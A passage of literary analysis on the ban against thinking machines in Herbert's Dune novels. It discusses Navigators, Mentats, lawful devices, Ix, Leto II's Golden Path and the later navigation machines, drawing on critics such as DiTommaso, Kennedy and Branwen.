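Navigators depend on melange, which comes only from Arrakis, and an addict who stops taking it dies. At the end of *Dune*, a fleet carrying the armies of the Great Houses waits above the planet, and Paul threatens to destroy the spice for good. The Guildsmen can see that he is able to. Without melange, he tells them, "the eye that looks ahead to the safe course is closed forever." They order the ships home, and the emperor, whose throne depends on the Guild, has little left to bargain with.

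In a passage that DiTommaso quotes, Paul decides that the Guild is to blame for its own predicament. It could have seized Arrakis long before, but its Navigators avoided the risk. In politics, as in steering their ships, they always chose "the clear, safe course", which led down into stagnation.

The Bene Gesserit also depend on melange. Bronso writes in *Dune Messiah* that without it their Reverend Mothers could not perform their feats, and that billions of ordinary citizens would die of withdrawal. Mohiam's description of computers as a "crutch" is therefore unfortunate, since humanity survived losing them but much of the Imperium could not survive losing the drug.

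Herbert states outright that Mentats replaced computers, but readers have to infer that Navigators did. Many take it for granted. Shmoop's *Thufir Hawat* states that after the revolt humans trained themselves to do the machines' jobs, the Guild by flying ships and the Mentats by thinking. Kennedy is more careful and says it is implied that the Guild filled a gap left by the war. The glossary partly supports her, since it describes the Guild as the second school of mental and physical training to follow the Jihad. But Herbert never says in the first novel that computers steered the earlier ships. According to the appendix on religion, travel before the Guild's monopoly was slow and uncertain and relied on "a hodgepodge of methods", which could have included computers or depended largely on luck. The inference is stronger in the later books, where the Ixians build machines that can do a Navigator's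 work.

### Specialists and stagnation

DiTommaso thinks the ban made civilisation stagnate and brought technology to a "specialized and codified halt". On his account, higher mathematics became confined to the Guild, people went on using technical terms that were thousands of years old, and a rigid class system kept everyone in place. Mohiam says the revolt forced human minds to develop, but because the amount of training a person received depended on rank, those minds belonged mostly to nobles and the specialists who served them. A duke who relies on a Mentat also still hands over part of his thinking, though to a man who can argue with him.

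The specialists know little about one another. Hawat has served the Atreides for three generations but does not know what a Bene Gesserit can do. Jessica cannot understand Harkonnen battle language, and hardly anyone has a true picture of the Fremen. This ignorance helps to explain why Hawat wrongly suspects Jessica of treachery, because a Mentat who knew about the Voice might have realised that she had simpler ways of ruining the duke. Paul wins partly because he combines training as a Mentat, fighter and ruler with his mother's arts and, later, the effects of the spice.

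DiTommaso's argument is strong on the effects but weaker on the cause. He notes that the Landsraad, the assembly of the Great Houses, had been meeting for two thousand years by the time of the religious commission that followed the revolt, so the ban can't have created it. He also attributes the return of sword-fighting and noble warriors partly to the personal shield, which stops fast projectiles, and O'Reilly says the shield encouraged the feudal order too. Not everyone within the fiction approved of specialists. Herbert invents a Mentat handbook for *Children of Dune* in which Mentats must be generalists, because experts lead quickly into chaos.

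Kennedy is more interested in how the ban helps readers accept the story. A novel with starships has to explain why it has no computers, and people who can calculate like machines or kill with a trained hand could easily seem absurd. The revolt explains both the missing computers and the trained people. Kennedy borrows from Mark J. P. Wolf, a theorist of imaginary worlds, the idea that readers accept an invention more easily when it fits what they already know, and she argues that Herbert's first readers knew enough to accept these characters. Psychologists in the 1950s had begun to describe the brain as a kind of computer, and until about 1945 the word "computer" had meant a person who solved equations. Herbert's grandmother, who had little education, was extraordinarily good with figures.

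This is convincing for the Mentats and for much of the Bene Gesserit training, which Herbert could base on yoga, psychology and the study of language. It is weaker for the Navigators, since practising mathematics doesn't enable anyone to see the future. For them, as Kennedy says, Herbert could rely on what people in the 1960s were hearing about mind-expanding drugs, and he left the rest unexplained.

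## Machines that survived the ban or returned despite it

The people of the first novel have no computers, but they fly aircraft with beating wings, mine spice with factories on tracks and light their rooms with floating globes. Herbert comes closest to defining what the ban allowed in the glossary entry for the servok, a "clock-set mechanism to perform simple tasks". He calls it one of the limited "automatic" devices still lawful after the Butlerian Jihad. He puts *automatic* in quotation marks, perhaps because the word overstates what these devices can do.

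### Where the limit ran

A servok does a set task at a set time and doesn't need to sense anything, but other everyday devices do. A poison snooper detects traces of poison, and a palm lock opens only to the hand its owner has keyed it to. So the ban allows a machine to sense something and react to it, at least in one fixed way.

The hunter-seeker is a harder case. This common assassin's weapon is a floating sliver of metal that burrows into its victim, but someone has to steer it from a nearby control console. One attacks Paul in his bedroom soon after his family reaches Arrakis. The operator, hidden elsewhere in the house, watches through the weapon's eye. The field that holds the weapon up distorts the picture, and in the dim light he can only look for movement. Paul knows this and stands still. When the housekeeper opens the door, the weapon darts towards her and Paul catches it.

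The hunter-seeker sent to kill Paul Atreides is steered by a human operator, and Paul survives by keeping still so that the operator can't see him. A weapon that could find its own target would have killed him. The ban is the obvious reason nobody uses one, though Herbert doesn't say so. Perhaps, after ten thousand years, nobody in the Imperium knows how to build one.

People also do jobs that a reader would expect a machine to do. On Arrakis, a "weather scanner" is a person who plants poles in the sand and reads the marks storms leave on them. A pocket calculator seems no more objectionable than a servok, but nobody in the novel uses one. By custom, people apparently avoided anything that resembled a computer, even if the commandment allowed it.

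By *Dune Messiah* the rich have become less careful. Alia practises against a fencing machine that gets faster as she scores. In *Dune notes*, Branwen calls it the closest thing to a robot in the *Dune* universe. Even without a computer brain, it has to respond to a skilled opponent, which no servok could do. Owning one is "the shibboleth of this age", a sign of belonging to the right set, but the machine also carries "the taint of old immorality", which may be part of the attraction. Nobody suggests that Alia, the emperor's sister, is breaking a law.

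Stilgar shows a milder discomfort in the opening chapter of *Children of Dune*, when he checks on Paul's sleeping twins with a device that detects large living bodies. The device irritates him even while he depends on it. Herbert doesn't connect this irritation with the Jihad. Stilgar resents much of what the Imperium has brought to the desert, so he may simply dislike foreign gadgets.

### Ix and Richese

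The glossary of the first novel ranks the planets Ix and Richese together as "supreme in machine culture". The same entry says that both "escaped the more severe effects of the Butlerian Jihad". Herbert doesn't explain how, but refers the reader to *The Last Jihad*, an imaginary scholarly work. Richese is known for miniaturization, and Ixian projectors for three-dimensional images are commonly considered the best.

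The glossary of *Dune* says that Richese and Ix "escaped the more severe effects of the Butlerian Jihad", which implies that they suffered some of the milder ones. It also means that the revolt was uneven, which agrees with the statement in *Dune Messiah* that the thinking machines had been "wiped from most of the universe". One guess is that the victors spared these two planets of skilled makers because they still needed some kinds of machines.

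Ten thousand years after the Jihad, Ix is an ordinary member of the Imperium and sells its goods openly. When Ix asks Paul for a constitution in *Dune Messiah*, he refuses because he thinks constitutions lead to tyranny, not because of what the Ixians make.

Herbert describes no institution that enforces the ban on thinking machines. In the six novels, no inspector visits a workshop and no court tries a builder. The only hint of an authority is the word "permitted" in the servok entry, which implies that someone once decided what to permit, but Herbert doesn't say who. By contrast, the Imperium has strict rules on other matters. The Great Convention, the truce between the emperor, the Great Houses and the Guild, forbids the use of atomic weapons against people, and the penalty is the destruction of the offender's planet. Paul takes this seriously enough to have a defence ready when he blasts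 a gap in a mountain range with his family's atomics, which is that he aimed at a natural feature. Officials also supervise feuds and the transfer of planets.

Baron Harkonnen shows how other people's beliefs could keep the ban in force even for someone who did not share them. He has no religious scruples and grumbles about his Mentat, yet he never tries to buy a computer. He may fear what others would do if they found out, or there may be none for sale because others obey the ban.

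### Leto II and the Ixians

By the time of *God Emperor of Dune*, Leto II's body is mostly that of a sandworm, the giant creature of the Arrakis desert, and he travels on a cart that the Ixians built for him. He knows that they also make devices "in the image of the mind", but he reflects that he can only let them continue and admits, "I buy from them!"

Leto II relies on Ixian technology for his secret journals. He records them with a dictatel, a machine that prints his unspoken thoughts, and hides the volumes in an Ixian vault. The dictatel is far more advanced than a servok, one of the simple automatic devices permitted after the Jihad. In the opening pages of *God Emperor of Dune*, a speaker announces the discovery of the journals long after Leto's death and cites as evidence of their authenticity that a dictatel "of truly ancient make" printed them. In the journals, Leto remarks that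 the Ixians still make questionable devices, and he thanks them for it.

Leto polices the Ixians mostly by reminding them of the danger in what they do, and he uses force when they hide something from him. They have built a chamber that prescience can't reach, and in it they have raised Hwi Noree, an ambassador designed to charm him. He sends his army of women, the Fish Speakers, to Ix to find out how it was done. This is the closest Herbert comes to showing a ruler act against illegal machines, but Leto acts because he couldn't see inside the chamber, and the commandment doesn't forbid hiding people.

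Leto also suppresses the training of Mentats, the human computers who exist because of the ban, while he buys from Ix, the planet that ignores it. He enforces the ban only where it helps him protect his own position and his plan for humanity.

He does think machines are dangerous, however, and explains why to Siona, a young rebel descended from his twin sister, when he takes her alone into the desert to test her. He tells her that machines "increase the number of things we can do without thinking", and that the things people do without thinking are the real danger. He points out how long she has been walking without a thought for the face mask of her stillsuit, the desert clothing that saves the body's moisture. She protests that he could have warned her, and he replies that a warning would have increased her dependency.

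A face mask is an odd example, because it has nothing like a mind, but it shows how much Leto's objection differs from the commandment. A servok is lawful because it is too simple to resemble a human mind, yet it exists so that someone can stop thinking about a task. By Leto's standard, it might do more harm than a cleverer machine whose owner watched it closely. His own rule would also fail this standard, because a whole civilisation has left its decisions to him for 3,500 years. He knows this, and he means people to become so sick of his rule that they never depend on anyone in that way again.

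### Siona's vision and the Golden Path

Siona has lost too much water because she neglected her mask, and Leto lets her drink the moisture that collects in the folds of skin around his face. It is full of spice and gives her a vision of machines hunting the last people alive. She smells blood and entrails and sees "the cowering humans in their burrows", who know only that they can't escape. The sound of the machines keeps getting nearer, and she finds the same scene wherever she looks.

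Siona's vision shows a catastrophe that Leto has already averted, though some readers understandably take it for a glimpse of the Butlerian Jihad, since spice can open ancestral memory as well as the future. The narrator mentions that no ancestral presences will stay in her mind afterwards. The vision is also meant to show her the purpose of Leto's plan, the Golden Path, which can't prevent something that happened thirteen thousand years earlier. Leto tells her that without him there would by now be no people anywhere.

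*Dune notes* also addresses how Siona could see the hunted people if they were descended from her, since she and her descendants are invisible to prescience. Its answer is that she sees a future without the Golden Path, in which those descendants don't exist.

Leto already warns of extinction in *Children of Dune*. When his father asks whether the Typhoon Struggle, a great conflict that Leto foresees, is really necessary, Leto replies that otherwise "humans will be extinguished", without mentioning machines. He is more specific in *God Emperor of Dune*, where he considers Ixian attempts to develop a hunter-seeker that would guide itself and adapt. The hunter-seeker in Paul's bedroom in *Dune* needs a man at a console to steer it, and Paul can avoid detection by standing still, which would not work against the Ixian version.

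Branwen thinks it is extremely clear that machines of this kind would have killed everyone. The end of the novel supports this. As he dies, Leto tells Siona and Duncan Idaho not to fear the Ixians, who can still make the machines but "no longer can make arafel", his word for the darkness at the end of everything. He has arranged for some people to survive even if someone builds such machines.

The arrangement depends on getting people beyond any single enemy's reach. When Idaho, whom the Tleilaxu have regrown for Leto many times, asks whether he could escape to some frontier, Leto tells him there is none. He compares humanity to "a single-celled creature" that grows but does not separate. A power that could reach one inhabited planet could eventually reach all of them. Leto therefore keeps people at home under a suffocating peace for thousands of years. When he dies, their pent-up desire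 to leave drives enormous numbers of them beyond the known worlds, in a migration called the Scattering.

Distance doesn't protect people from a hunter that can foresee where they will go. According to SuperSummary's guide to *God Emperor of Dune*, Siona is the purpose of Leto's breeding programme because she carries a trait that protects people from "prescient hunters". Herbert doesn't explain exactly how a machine would gain prescience. But in the same novel the Ixians are working on a machine to replace the Guild's Navigators, who steer by foresight, and a hunting machine with that ability would be almost impossible to outrun. Siona's descendants spread the trait through the Scattering. In a document at the end of the novel, a much later writer writes that "No death can find all of humankind."

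The Ixians' hidden chambers lead to no-ships, vessels that hide everyone aboard from prescience. *Dune notes* counts this technology, along with Siona's trait and the Scattering, among the things that saved humanity. A successful crusade against Ix would have removed the threat of the hunting machines, at least for a time, but it would also have removed one of the defences against them.

### After the Guild's monopoly

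In *God Emperor of Dune*, Ix is still developing the navigation machine. Leto observes that Guildsmen cooperate with Ix but distrust it, because a working machine would end the Guild's monopoly on space travel. They still have a strong reason to help, since their Navigators can't work without spice and Leto controls what is left of it.

By the time of *Heretics of Dune*, about fifteen hundred years after Leto II's death, navigation machines work and the Guild has lost its monopoly. The Tleilaxu have learned to make melange in tanks, so Navigators no longer need Arrakis, but shipowners no longer need Navigators. Herbert doesn't explain how the machines work, so it is unclear whether they are likenesses of the human mind. They certainly break the principle that man may not be replaced, but no crusade follows. The characters treat them as a fact of trade and strategy, and even the Guild, which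 had the most to lose, doesn't appeal to the commandment to save itself.

Other Ixian devices act much more directly on the mind. In *Heretics of Dune*, captors can use an Ixian probe to extract a prisoner's memories. The leaders of the Bene Gesserit regard the probe as a danger to their secrets and protect themselves from it with a drug called shere.

In *Chapterhouse: Dune*, the Bene Gesserit hold Scytale, a Tleilaxu leader, prisoner on a no-ship, where he wishes he had a link to "Shipsystems". This reminds Branwen of Ship, the artificial mind in Herbert's *Destination: Void* books. Herbert may have intended the echo, but Scytale seems to want information and control of the vessel, and nothing in his remark suggests that the system thinks. Still, the Bene Gesserit, who once taught Paul about the evils of the machines, now have something very like a computer on the no-ship.

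The ban hasn't quite disappeared. Branwen observes that neither the Bene Gesserit nor the Tleilaxu use sentient machines, although both would gain a great deal from them, and finds this hard to explain. Both groups are self-aware enough to have noticed their own taboo. Self-interest may explain the sisters' restraint, because they live by selling and using trained human minds, and a machine that could do the same work would make them less valuable. Self-interest explains less well why the Tleilaxu, who will alter almost any living thing for a customer, also abstain. But *Heretics of Dune* reveals that they have secretly been devout all along. If their faith includes the old commandment, they may be among the last people who keep it because they think it is true.

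The Bene Gesserit come to accept artificial reproduction, which Mohiam had thought contrary to the lessons of the Jihad. In *Chapterhouse: Dune*, the Honored Matres, a violent sisterhood returned from the Scattering, are destroying the order's planets one after another. The Bene Gesserit adopt the Tleilaxu tanks, although they find them repellent.
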